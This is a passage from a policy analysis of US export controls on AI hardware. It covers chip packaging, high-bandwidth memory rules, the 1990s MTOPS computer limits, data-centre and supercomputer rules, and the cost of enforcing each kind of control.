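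A packager can also avoid TSVs by using simple bridges or an organic connecting layer, but HBM makers can't, because every layer of a stack needs them. The limits on etching machines therefore probably do more to slow Chinese memory makers than to stop Chinese companies from joining logic dies.

The 2024 rule also controls design software for packages with several dies, if the software handles complex three-dimensional layouts and simulates how signals degrade or interfere with one another. BIS added that a key which unlocks or renews software needs a licence whenever the software does. A Chinese packager that already uses American design tools could therefore lose them when its subscription expires, whereas a machine it had imported before a ban would keep working at least until it needed parts. The packager could still switch to Chinese software or use an illegal copy.

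Chinese-made machines may eventually weaken the equipment controls. AsiaAI.FYI's *China’s Advanced Packaging Push* (2026), a newsletter article, names Naura, AMEC and Huahai Qingke as Chinese equipment makers expanding into packaging. Packaging machines are a more realistic goal for them than the most advanced lithography machines, because packaging features are thousands of times larger than a transistor's.

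### Approved and unapproved packagers

TSMC packages most of the leading accelerators itself. Intel, Samsung, ASE and Amkor can do comparable work, though their methods and capacity differ. The American list of approved OSATs covers a wider group of companies, which BIS chose because it trusts them to count transistors honestly. 이 reports that six of the 24 companies are Korean: Samsung Electronics, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semiconductor and Steco. Approval doesn't mean that a company can build an AI accelerator, since Doosan Tesna mainly tests chips and Steco mainly packages display driver chips.

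No Chinese packager is on the list, according to *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. Chinese-owned plants in other countries can't be added either, because BIS looks at where the ultimate parent company is headquartered. As a result, TSMC can't clear a die by sending it to a Chinese packager for a count. But the list applies only to dies that someone wants to clear for export, so it doesn't stop a Chinese packager from joining dies that SMIC delivers.

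### What Tongfu got from AMD

Withholding know-how is harder than withholding machines, as Wilcox shows with a sale AMD made in 2016. AMD sold 85% of its two packaging plants, in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, to affiliates of Tongfu Microelectronics, a large Chinese packager, for about $371 million. A Chinese state investment fund provided about three-quarters of the money. The American committee that screens foreign investment didn't review the sale, which Washington regarded as a routine restructuring of a low-value business.

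The plants came with a licence to AMD's packaging technology. Tongfu told Chinese regulators that the licence was free, permanent and irrevocable, and that it would remain in force even if AMD sold its remaining share. The licence applies only at the two plants and Tongfu can't transfer it, but the plants may use it for any customer. Tongfu's filing also named HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, as an important customer.

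Wilcox concludes that American packaging controls, which began nine years later, can't restrict this technology. Wilcox is right about the licence, but the practical loss is harder to judge. AMD shared the methods its plants used in 2016, mainly for attaching dies to carriers. Wilcox considers them a foundation for advanced packaging, though AMD went to TSMC when it needed interposers and stacked dies for the MI300X. Huawei wasn't yet on the Entity List in 2016, so HiSilicon buying from Tongfu wasn't suspicious then. Wilcox found no public filing showing whether Tongfu had used AMD's technology for anyone else. Tongfu has declined to tell investors whether the Penang plant packages Huawei's Ascend chips.

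AMD's dependence on Tongfu may matter more now than the old licence. AMD bought $1.5 billion of services from their joint venture in the first nine months of 2025, 25% more than a year earlier, and Wilcox argues that no other supplier could handle that volume. Putting Tongfu on the Entity List would therefore disrupt a large part of AMD's processor business. Malaysia has been in the licensing area for AI chips since November 2026, but AMD is an approved designer and can clear dies for its ordinary processors with its own statement, so work for AMD in Penang can continue and the engineers there keep gaining experience.

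### China's packaging plants

Chinese companies are spending heavily on this kind of packaging. In June 2026, JCET, China's largest OSAT, opened a plant in Jiangyin (Li (2026), in *JCET opens 3D packaging plant to target AI power modules, CPO demand*) and announced a $1.15 billion plant in Shanghai (Shen (2026), in *China’s JCET to build new plant in Shanghai*). SJ Semiconductor has started building a 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) plant for 3D stacking, also in Shanghai (Li (2026), in *China advanced packaging maker SJ Semiconductor starts US$1.5bn 3DIC project*). The expansion goes well beyond the biggest companies. Li (2026), in *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs*, counts 20 packagers, including specialists and chiplet start-ups.

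Plants that companies announced or began to build in mid-2026 are poor evidence of current output. Chinese packagers don't publish yields for large AI packages, so the best evidence of what they can do is Huawei's 910C. Each 910C contains two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, and Huawei has delivered hundreds of thousands of them, so Chinese yields must be good enough for that volume. Lennart Heim has suggested that the 910C joins its two halves through the organic carrier, which would be much easier than Nvidia's method but give a much slower link. If so, the 910C is weak evidence that Chinese packagers could join ten small dies closely enough to act as one processor.

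Poor packaging yields also waste memory. At a 95% success rate for each attachment, a packager that joins ten logic dies and five HBM stacks before testing anything loses about half its memory to faulty packages. If it tests the joined logic dies before adding the memory, it loses about 23%. For a country short of HBM, the lost memory could matter more than the lost logic.

People disagree about whether packaging is now the main bottleneck. Wilcox cites a Chinese securities report that identified packaging capacity as the limit on AI chip supply, and Li (2026), in *JCET's US$1.1bn expansion shows where China's AI chip crunch is moving*, also sees the bottleneck moving into packaging and testing. But Epoch AI finds that memory limits Huawei. The two views are partly compatible, since stacking memory is itself advanced packaging. However, if ordinary packaging were the tighter limit, Huawei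 would have spare memory, and there is little sign that it does.

### How the HBM control works

The 2024 rule added a paragraph for memory, 3A090.c, to the entry that covers AI chips. BIS wrote that Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM and that it wanted to slow China's efforts to make such chips for itself. The new paragraph covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre:

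Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the package or stack in square millimetres

Typical figures show how far HBM is from other memory. The areas in the table are approximate.

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | Under 3A090.c? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 chip for a server | 5 | 90 | 0.05 | no |
| GDDR6 chip for a gaming card | 64 | 168 | 0.4 | no |
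| HBM2 stack | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | yes |
| HBM2E stack | 460 | 110 | 4.2 | yes |
| HBM3 stack | 819 | 120 | 6.8 | yes |

According to BIS, every HBM stack in production in 2024 exceeded the limit. The nearest ordinary memory reaches only about a fifth of it, so exporters can usually tell whether a product is over the limit. An accelerator designer could use ordinary memory instead, but matching the H100's 3.35 terabytes per second would take 53 GDDR6 chips. These would cover about 8,900 square millimetres of circuit board, compared with 600 for five HBM stacks.

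BIS chose bandwidth density over total bandwidth because buyers could otherwise avoid the limit by using more, smaller HBM chips, much like dividing a processor into chiplets. The memory rule has no floor like the TPP of 1,600 that small logic dies can get under, so a stack with half the bandwidth and half the area has the same density and still needs a licence.

Cutting an HBM3 stack into layers would lower the density, because each layer covers the same area as the stack but handles no more than about a quarter of the bandwidth. A single layer would have a density of roughly 1.7, which is below the limit. The definition refers to a package or a stack, so loose layers that a Chinese company stacked for itself might not need a licence under this paragraph of the rules. In practice, the three big makers sell finished stacks, and a customer who asked for loose layers would attract attention.

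A larger package can also lower the calculated density, because the rule uses the area of the package when a stack sits inside one. An HBM3 stack in a 410-square-millimetre package would be at the limit. A standalone memory product of that size would look odd, and BIS could remove the incentive to use oversized packages by measuring the stack itself.

The licence requirement covers shipments to China and other restricted destinations, and to companies headquartered there, wherever they receive the memory. BIS presumes it will refuse applications to supply Chinese companies. It also uses the foreign direct product rule to claim authority over Korean HBM made with American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the new control on data centres excludes HBM, which makes sense because data centres don't install memory stacks on their own.

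### Why memory is easier to police

HBM is easier to control than logic dies, mainly because officials don't need to work out what a stack is for. HBM goes mostly into AI accelerators, with smaller amounts in network chips and some scientific processors. A logic die might belong in a phone, a car or an AI accelerator, and TSMC needs its customer's help to find out which. The memory maker also designs the HBM stack itself, so it knows the bandwidth. Having only three big suppliers is a smaller advantage, since advanced foundries are also few and TSMC still made Huawei's dies.

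HBM also has few buyers. An ordinary phone company could order 20,000 wafers, but there are far fewer innocent explanations for an unknown company ordering 20,000 HBM stacks.

Smuggling makes this control harder to enforce. HBM stacks are largely interchangeable, so a stolen or diverted one can work in any accelerator with the right connections, whereas a custom logic die is useful only to the customer who designed it. The stacks are also small enough that the roughly 20,000 needed for the divided-H100 version of Huawei's full 8,192-processor system would take up less than two litres without their trays. Customs officers have little chance of finding such a shipment, so the control depends on records at the memory makers and packagers.

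BIS wrote such record-keeping into a licence exception for older HBM. The exception applies below a density of 3.3, so only HBM2 qualifies among the types in the table. An exporter based in the United States or a close ally may send the memory to a packaging plant in China, but it must ship directly to the plant and sell directly to the company that designed the chip. If the plant belongs to an American or allied company, it must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to that designer. Any other plant must return the finished packages to the exporter, who counts the HBM inside them. If the count differs from the amount shipped by more than 1%, the exporter must stop further shipments until it finds out why, and must resolve the discrepancy or report it to BIS within 60 days. The finished chips must also stay below the AI chip thresholds, except for some production that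 BIS permits separately.

This is a good model for checking packaging plants in general, because the exporter can count dies the same way as memory stacks. However, the 1% allowance means that a plant that received a million stacks could keep 10,000 of them, enough for 2,000 accelerators with five stacks each.

### Memory inside simple packages

The HBM paragraph doesn't cover memory packaged with logic if the package's dominant function is processing. BIS reasoned that the limits on processors were enough for those products. Without this exception, a network chip with some HBM would need a licence even if it were useless for AI.

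The exception assumes that nobody buys a package for the memory inside it. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Samsung HBM was reaching China in packages with a cheap logic die, and that recipients could remove the memory and use it in other chips. Such a package has too little computing power to reach any limit in 3A090.a or .b. SemiAnalysis is the main public source for this, and the number of stacks that reached China this way is unknown.

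BIS could argue that these packages need a licence under the existing text, because a token logic die does not make processing the dominant function. To do so, BIS would have to know about the package and show what it was for. The foundry presumption helps only against designers who are barred from using the transistor count, since a small die passes that test easily.

A simpler remedy would be to require a licence to export any package containing HBM to China, whatever its TPP. BIS did something close to this in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that the H20 and chips with similar memory bandwidth needed licences. A general rule would cover some harmless network chips and scientific processors, but far fewer products than the foundry presumption already covers.

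### The stockpile

Chinese companies bought a great deal of HBM before they needed a licence. A SemiWiki forum post (2026) describes Huawei as relying on Samsung memory from before the controls. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had accumulated 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of its 910C processors at eight stacks each. BIS published the control on 2 December 2024 but did not require exporters to comply until 31 December, so they had four more weeks to make deliveries.

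A stockpile that large delays a control's effect by a year or more. SemiAnalysis also estimated that Huawei shipped about 1.3 million accelerators in 2024 and 2025 combined. If each had used eight stacks, they would have taken 10.5 million of the 13 million. The true figure is probably lower because some of the accelerators were older models with fewer stacks. Still, the stockpile must have shrunk considerably, so the control should have more effect in 2026 and 2027 than in its first year.

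A new limit on packaging machines or on memory inside packages would give Chinese buyers the same reason to order early that led to the stockpile. BIS could reduce early ordering by making the limit effective on publication, as it did with parts of the 2024 rule, but journalists often report such plans months in advance.

### China's own HBM

CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM, the memory chips used to build HBM, is the most likely Chinese source of HBM in volume. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had delayed its HBM3 until the second half of 2026. By the end of August it was making small quantities of the newer HBM3E, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips*, which cites The Information. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon were testing the memory and hoped to use it in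 products in 2027, when CXMT also planned to expand production.

Two people familiar with the matter said in October that CXMT would begin producing advanced AI memory even though as few as 20% of its chips were usable (Reuters, *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026). Popa (*CXMT to start AI memory production*, 2026) puts the usable share at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and says production would start within two months.

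The loss seems to come mainly from making the memory dies, and less from stacking them. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) gives yields of 30% for the wafer stage and 70% for the later stages, which multiply to the reported total of 21%. The article also puts the memory's performance closer to HBM3 than to HBM3E. That fits an HBM3E packaging design that JCET showed in 2026, which Wccftech says targets 960 gigabytes per second per stack, compared with 819 for HBM3 and about 1,200 for good HBM3E.

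CXMT could make many memory stacks even with a yield of 20%, though they would be expensive. A wafer has room for about 530 memory dies of 120 square millimetres. At 20%, CXMT would get about 13 eight-layer stacks from each wafer, while a company with SK Hynix's yield would get 46. To make a million stacks a year, enough for 125,000 of Huawei's 910C processors, CXMT would need about 76,000 wafers, or 6,300 a month. It processes well over 100,000 wafers a month. The Chinese government would probably accept the cost, so the number of machines for etching TSVs and stacking dies is likely to matter more than the yield.

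Replacing the whole stockpile would be much harder. At the same yield, 13 million stacks would take nearly a million wafers.

It is unclear where Huawei gets its HBM. Eric Xu said in 2025 that the Ascend 950 would use HBM of Huawei's own design, with 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth in a version for reading prompts and 4 in a version for training and decoding. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that this memory is now on the market without a named source, although no Chinese maker yet produces HBM in volume. Huawei may have an unidentified domestic supplier, or it may be using foreign memory dies. Only the second would mean that the HBM control has a serious gap.

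### If the logic dies are made in China

Foundry controls lose their hold once SMIC makes the logic dies, so any alternative has to be judged in that situation.

| Control | Effect if the dies come from abroad | Effect if the dies come from China |
|---|---|---|
| Approved OSAT list | keeps Chinese packagers from clearing the dies | none |
| Licences for TSV machines | slows interposers and 3D stacking | the same |
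| Licences for packaging software | slows new designs | the same |
| HBM control | limits the number of accelerators | the same, while China lacks its own HBM |

The list of approved packagers fails this test because it is part of the foundry control. BIS does claim authority over packaging beyond the list. Its 2024 rule treated assembly, testing and packaging as part of producing an integrated circuit, so a chip that SMIC made and JCET packaged could come under American law because of the machines in either plant. But neither company is likely to apply for a licence to supply Huawei.

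Limits on packaging machines and software still apply, but they are a weak barrier. Chinese companies already package accelerators in volume, can avoid TSVs for some designs, and can buy equipment from domestic makers. Tighter limits on bonding machines would slow the move to closely joined chiplets, but they wouldn't stop Huawei from making more of its current products.

The HBM control works much better, because a stack does the same job whether SMIC or TSMC made the logic beside it. The control also applies equally to one large die and ten small ones, since dividing the logic doesn't reduce the bandwidth it needs. In 2026 it is probably the strictest limit on Huawei's output. Some work needs less of this memory, as Huawei's slower version of the 950 shows, but training and decoding need a lot.

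How long China's HBM shortage lasts depends on CXMT's expansion in 2027. The Investor, a Korean business publication, still places the company years behind Samsung and SK Hynix. But Chinese accelerators don't need the best HBM to be useful, and a few million mediocre stacks a year would remove most of the shortage. A ban on selling HBM to China would then achieve little, and the United States would have to rely on controlling the machines CXMT uses to make its own.

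## Can whole systems be controlled instead?

Export controls could instead limit the total performance of a computer or data centre, which doesn't change when a chip is divided into chiplets. The United States controlled computers this way in the 1990s, but the controls failed, largely because buyers could link machines that were each below the limit.

### The 1990s limits on computers

US rules then rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Like TPP, this was a calculated peak. A 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit one as two-thirds. In a machine with several processors, each processor after the first added at most three-quarters of its speed, and less if its links to the others were slow. But the rules didn't combine the ratings of separate computers on an ordinary office network, so twenty networked workstations counted as twenty small computers.

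The government relaxed its limits in January 1996, relying on a Stanford University study of which computers export controls could still restrict, *Building on the Basics* by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995). According to *Export Controls* (1998), a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress, the study concluded that trying to control machines below 7,000 MTOPS would cost government and industry too much, become less and less effective, and harm the credibility of export controls. Civilian buyers in China and Russia could therefore get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, though military buyers had a lower limit.

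GAO found that the study lacked evidence that such computers were available worldwide or that the government had too few resources to control them. The study also didn't include an assessment of what countries of concern could do with the machines. But the government kept raising the limit as ordinary computers improved.

| Announced | Licence limit for civilian buyers in China and Russia (MTOPS) |
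|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The five increases between July 1999 and January 2002 multiplied the limit by 27. In 1999 Apple advertised the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, as so fast that the government restricted its export.

Clusters were a bigger problem than fast desktops. In 1994 engineers at NASA linked 16 ordinary Intel processors over a standard network to make a cheap scientific computer, and many universities copied the design. Three years earlier, an Indian government centre had unveiled a supercomputer built from transputers, small British processors designed to work in groups, after the United States refused to sell India the Cray it wanted. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing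 for members of Congress, counts a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer.

In December 2000, a few months after the limit reached 28,000, GAO concluded that the system was ineffective. It controlled individual machines, so it could not stop a country from linking many uncontrolled ones to exceed the limit.

Buyers could also exceed the limit by upgrading a computer later, which is even closer to the chiplet problem. *Concerns Over High Performance*, part of a House committee's 1999 report on China, describes a Defense Department warning that a buyer could declare a computer below 7,000 MTOPS and later add processors of less than 2,000 MTOPS each, which sellers did not have to report. Adding one 1,900 MTOPS processor to a 6,000 MTOPS machine would have been enough, because three-quarters of the processor's speed would have counted, bringing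 the total to 7,425.

In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counts only operations of 64 bits or more and gives extra weight to vector processors, the kind in traditional supercomputers. Its limit has since risen from 0.75 to 70 trillion weighted operations per second. It measures AI hardware poorly because that hardware mostly works with 16 bits or fewer, so BIS needed new measures for AI chips in 2022.

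### How AI accelerators differ

Any computer shop sold the building blocks of a 1990s cluster, and dozens of manufacturers made them. Today, a few companies design the leading AI accelerators, and nearly all of them depend on one Taiwanese foundry and three memory makers. Gaming cards, the closest equivalent to a 1990s workstation, are easy to buy but bad at training large models.

The work differs too. Many jobs for which governments wanted fast computers, such as testing possible keys to a code, could run on a slow office network because they split into pieces that hardly need to communicate. Training a large model requires a faster network.

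The case for controlling the computers was also weaker in the 1990s than it is now. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer wrote in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) that controls could work only if some important security problems were impossible, or much harder, to solve without such computers. That was doubtful for nuclear weapons, because the United States had designed most of its own warheads on machines slower than a late-1990s desktop. AI developers, however, keep finding uses for more computing power, so a country with a tenth as much as its rival is at a disadvantage even if it can train some kind of model.

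These differences mostly favour today's controls, but consumer products are again catching up with fixed limits. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card exceeds the TPP limit of 4,800 that BIS set for AI chips in 2022. In January 2026, BIS began to consider exports to China of chips with a TPP of up to 21,000. These chips still need a licence, unlike the computers that the government stopped controlling in the 1990s.

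### Servers that contain a controlled chip

ECCN 4A090, which BIS created in October 2022, is the main entry for servers and other computers that contain a chip controlled under 3A090. Servers that also fall under an older entry, often because they encrypt data, can stay in that entry with a ".z" added to its number. The AI chip controls also apply to these servers.

A server with a single H100 therefore needs a licence for China, but a cabinet with 72 separate boards, each with a tenth of an H100's performance, does not. The cabinet's total TPP is roughly 114,000, about as much as seven H100s.

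Entry 4A090 is still useful because it stops sellers from avoiding the chip controls by installing the chips in a server first, but it doesn't cover later upgrades. A server shipped with empty slots is outside 4A090, and the customer can fill the slots afterwards. This matters if each added part is below the limits, but not if the customer adds H100s, which need their own licence.

### Supercomputers in China

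The October 2022 rule on parts for Chinese supercomputers comes closest to limiting whole systems, because it is based on the installation's total performance, whether or not each chip is controlled.

This makes the rule stronger against chiplets than the thresholds are. It has its own foreign direct product rule, so American law can reach a weak die from Taiwan if the seller knows it will go into a Chinese supercomputer. A foundry that knew this about an order of dies a tenth the size of an H100's would need a licence, even though each die is below the chip limits.

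The definition counts only performance within 41,600 cubic feet, which a note in the rule equates with 6,400 square feet of floor, enough for 400 cabinets. The space limit keeps the rule from adding up computers scattered around a city. It is hard to exploit because 400 cabinets reach the threshold of 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second if they average 500 trillion each, and one server with eight H100s performs about 536 trillion.

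The definition's reliance on 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic is a bigger weakness, because some designers now leave out most of the 64-bit circuits for commercial reasons. By Nvidia's ratings, its B300 accelerator, released in 2025, performs about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second, compared with 67 trillion for the older H100. Reaching the 64-bit limit of 100 quadrillion would take roughly 77,000 B300s. Reaching the 32-bit limit takes only about 2,700, so that limit still works for this chip, but a Chinese designer could cut the 32-bit circuits as well.

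BIS could close this gap by adding a TPP limit to the definition. The 1,500 H100s needed to reach the current 64-bit limit have a combined TPP of about 24 million. A limit at that level would treat H100s much as the rule does now and would also cover machines built only for AI. Small dies would count in full toward the limit, though a buyer could still get them by lying about their use.

### Renting 758 H100s

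Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an accelerator could lawfully rent it in another country. BIS had held in 2009, and again in 2014, that export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley's summary of the new rule.

The November rule narrows that position by controlling the hardware. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster puts the limit at 12 million aggregate TPP, which is about 758 H100s, though the number of chips varies by processor.

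| Processor | TPP of each | Number that reaches 12 million TPP | In 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 333 | yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 574 | yes |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | yes |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 5,068 | no |
| One-tenth of an H100 | 1,583 | 7,581 | no |
| Nvidia RTX 4060 | about 970 | 12,371 | no |

The limit is low by industry standards. Ninety-five servers with eight H100s each are enough to reach it, and together they draw about a megawatt. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the November rule rescinded, would have given many countries a quota 66 times as large. Each country's quota would have been 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end processors, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

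Even so, a patient customer can do a lot with 758 H100s. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million hours of processor time on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. At that speed, 758 processors would take about five months. Training a model on the scale of the leading American companies' models would take far longer, so the limit does more to prevent frontier training than other useful work.

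### Linked data centres and exemptions

The rule counts linked data centres together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator has three sites in Malaysia with 300 H100s each, all rented to Chinese companies. Each site has a TPP of about 4.7 million, which is well below the limit if the sites are truly separate. If the operator runs them as one system, the total is about 14.2 million and its supplier needs a licence.

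A customer could also rent the three sites from unrelated companies and link them with its own software. The suppliers might then not know about one another. Whether the sites count as linked could depend on how BIS interprets "digital links" in the definition. The MTOPS formula left out a similar case, office networks, but the new rule has wording that could cover this one.

It is also unclear whether the rule counts Chinese customers in the same data centre separately or together. Wiley's summary refers to computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". If the rule counted each customer separately, an operator could rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies without a licence. BIS could clarify this when it revises the rule after the comment period. Only computing supplied to Chinese companies appears to count, so Morrison Foerster suggests that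 operators may want to separate it from what they supply to everyone else.

The limit also applies to chips already abroad. If a Thai company buys 2,000 H100s for a local bank and later rents them to a Chinese AI developer, the owner or operator must then get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Data centres that supplied Chinese companies before the rule took effect have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

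The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that an online shop or social network shows each user. BIS considers these harmless, but a large recommender runs on much the same accelerators as a language model. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, needs both kinds of system, and an operator can't easily tell from outside which one is running.

The rule also appears not to cover chips that stay in the United States, because it applies to exports and transfers within foreign countries. A Chinese company might therefore rent computing power in the United States that it could not rent in Malaysia without a licence, though the American cloud provider can cut it off immediately if officials object.

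### The chip definition underneath the limit

The 12 million limit applies to a total, so using chiplets should not get around it. But the rule covers only items in 3A090, 4A090 and the related .z entries, so a data centre with none of these needs no licence under the rule, however high its combined performance.

Nvidia's H20 is outside 3A090, so a Thai operator with 10,000 H20s could supply about 24 million TPP to Chinese customers, twice the November limit, without owning any chips that the rule covers. This service would be valuable to customers who want to run models.

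The same reasoning applies to 7,581 separately packaged tenth-size H100 dies. If someone joins them into full-size packages first, each package exceeds the chip limits and the data centre rule can apply. If they stay on separate boards, neither the chip rule nor the data centre rule covers them, whatever the total for the data centre, though the foundry presumption might have stopped them earlier.

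Whether weak chips count towards the 12 million matters only in a mixed data centre. Suppose a site rents out 700 H100s and 1,000 RTX 4060s. The H100s have a combined TPP of about 11.1 million and the gaming cards just under 1 million. Counting both would put the site barely over the limit, so its supplier would need a licence for the H100s but not for the gaming cards.

So the November rule, unlike the supercomputer rule, depends on the definition of a controlled chip, and any gap in that definition is also a gap in the data centre limit. BIS sensibly chose this narrower scope because otherwise any processor could trigger the rule, and every seller of ordinary servers would have to ask its customers about Chinese clients.

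### Hardware that limits its own links

Some researchers propose building the limit on total system size into the chip. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public for technical ways to stop controlled chips from working together in numbers large enough to train AI models of concern. A chip with such a limit might qualify for easier export, because a buyer could use it for modest work but not add it to a large cluster.

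Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, described one way to do this in 2024 and called it a fixed set. The maker assigns each processor to a small group and gives the group's members cryptographic keys. Processors exchange data at full speed only with others that hold the right keys, and over a much slower connection with any other processor.

The effect on training follows from the formula for pooling results in the section on combining small chips. A model with 70 billion parameters has about 140 gigabytes of results to combine at 16 bits each. With many groups, this takes about twice 140 gigabytes divided by the bandwidth of each group's outside connection, which is 5.6 seconds at 50 gigabytes per second and 280 seconds at 1 gigabyte per second. If each training step otherwise takes ten seconds, the slower connection makes training take almost thirty times as long. Answering users'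 questions would hardly slow down, because it sends only a little text over the outside connection.

Training methods that communicate less would weaken the limit. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, which lets groups of processors train separately for hundreds of steps before combining results. If the groups in the example combined results every 500 steps, the slow connection would add less than 6% to the training time. The original tests used models with at most 400 million parameters. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on computers on three continents. That model is still small, but large enough to make a bandwidth limit look less permanent than it did when the Bureau asked for ideas.

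The owner of a chip can also attack the limit itself, with physical access to the hardware and years to try. In a discouraging precedent, Nvidia sold the RTX 3060 gaming card in 2021 with a limit on cryptocurrency mining, then accidentally removed the limit in a test version of the card's software. A limit built into the circuits and tied to secret keys would be harder to defeat, but nobody has shown that one can withstand attacks by a well-funded government laboratory.

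A simpler objection for chiplets is that the limit works only if the designer includes it. Nvidia has a reason to do so because it wants permission to sell, but a Chinese company that orders small dies through a front company does not. That company would need fast links between the dies in a package, and it would design those links itself. BIS could require foundries to reject dies without the limit, but they would then have to inspect design files that they often can't interpret.

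The old computer controls already limit the speed of links between computers. Entry 4A003 still covers equipment designed to combine computers through external connections faster than 2 gigabytes per second each, but it exempts network cards and passive cables. Ordinary data centres now use network cards 25 times that fast, so a strict limit on linking equipment would affect nearly every modern server.

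### Counting the chips in a data centre

A limit on total performance also requires someone to check the total. Ansari's criticism that the controls assume verification without providing for it applies strongly here, because a rented data centre can change customers in an afternoon. Broadly, proposals for checking either track the chips or examine the work they do.

Inspectors can check a register of chips without looking at every chip. If 5% of the registered chips are missing, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling is practical with a cooperative operator in Singapore or Malaysia. It works only if the operator doesn't know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose and each chip has an identity that is hard to copy.

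A chip's response time could also show roughly where it is. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a trusted server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. The nearest part of the Chinese mainland or Hainan is nearly twice as far away. The test works only if the chip signs its reply with a key that the owner can't move to another machine. It can't show who is renting the chip.

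Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later compare the records with the developer's account of the training run and look for unexplained gaps. The comparison could help them tell an exempt recommender system from a language model. The scheme requires secure hardware and a way to protect commercial secrets, and it would have to work on every make of chip in the data centre.

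All of this is easier for H100s than for unregistered parts. Measuring electricity use would at least cover the weak chips, since 12,371 RTX 4060s would draw about 1.4 megawatts by Nvidia's ratings, compared with about half a megawatt for 758 H100s alone. But many ordinary data centres draw tens of megawatts for work unrelated to AI, so an inspector can use power readings to find buildings that might deserve a visit, but not to determine which ones break the rule.

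### Systems built inside China

American rules on whole systems can do little about a machine that a Chinese company builds at home from Chinese parts. Huawei's full 8,192-processor system has a TPP of about 64 million, more than five times the limit for rented computing, but no chip in it needs to cross a border after manufacture. The supercomputer rule can still forbid foreign suppliers from knowingly selling parts for such a machine. This constrains Huawei while it needs foreign memory, though a separate control already covers that memory.

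Smuggled parts are only slightly easier to restrict. The 95 servers needed to reach 12 million TPP weigh about 12 tonnes without packaging, which one lorry can carry. Officials can ask an exporter where the servers are going before they cross the border, but once they are in China, the United States needs China's permission to inspect the building that houses them. The 1990s rules faced the same problem. The House committee's report found that the United States had checked only once how a buyer in China was using a high-performance computer.

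## What does it cost to enforce each kind of control?

BIS has fewer than 600 employees, and Congress gave it about $235 million for fiscal 2026, up from $191 million the year before. Its staff license and police exports of chips as well as machine tools, aircraft parts, chemicals and thousands of other products. About a dozen of its officers work abroad, and for years one officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia.

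In fiscal 2023 these officers and their colleagues made more than 1,500 checks on foreign buyers, a record, covering every kind of product. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* calls BIS under-resourced and recommends posting more staff to the places that smuggled chips pass through. Even with twice as many officers, BIS would have to rely on companies for most of the checking, so the cost of a control depends largely on which companies do it and what they can find out.

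### Who has to know what

| Control | What someone must find out | Whom they must check | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | where the chip ends up | distributors, server makers and every later owner | sellers, then BIS |
| Dies and wafers | what the die will do once packaged, and who really ordered it | hundreds of chip designers | foundries |
| Packaging | how many dies and memory stacks go into each package | packagers and their customers | packagers |
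| Memory | who will use the stacks | a small number of buyers | three memory makers |
| Whole systems | who rents the chips, and which sites are linked | every large data centre with controlled chips | data-centre operators |

Finished accelerators are easy to classify because their makers publish the speed. Enforcement becomes expensive after the sale, when a server may pass through a distributor and a leasing company before reaching China. Tang and Tran (2026) report in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the licences for H200s require the seller to identify the buyer's own users, restrict resale and keep out unauthorised remote users. They expect these conditions to be very hard to audit in China, where a shell company can hide the real user.

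Enforcing controls on dies takes more judgement at the start. TSMC reported making 11,878 different products for 522 customers in 2024, counting all its processes, and most of them have nothing to do with AI. Memory makers need far less judgement because HBM has so few uses.

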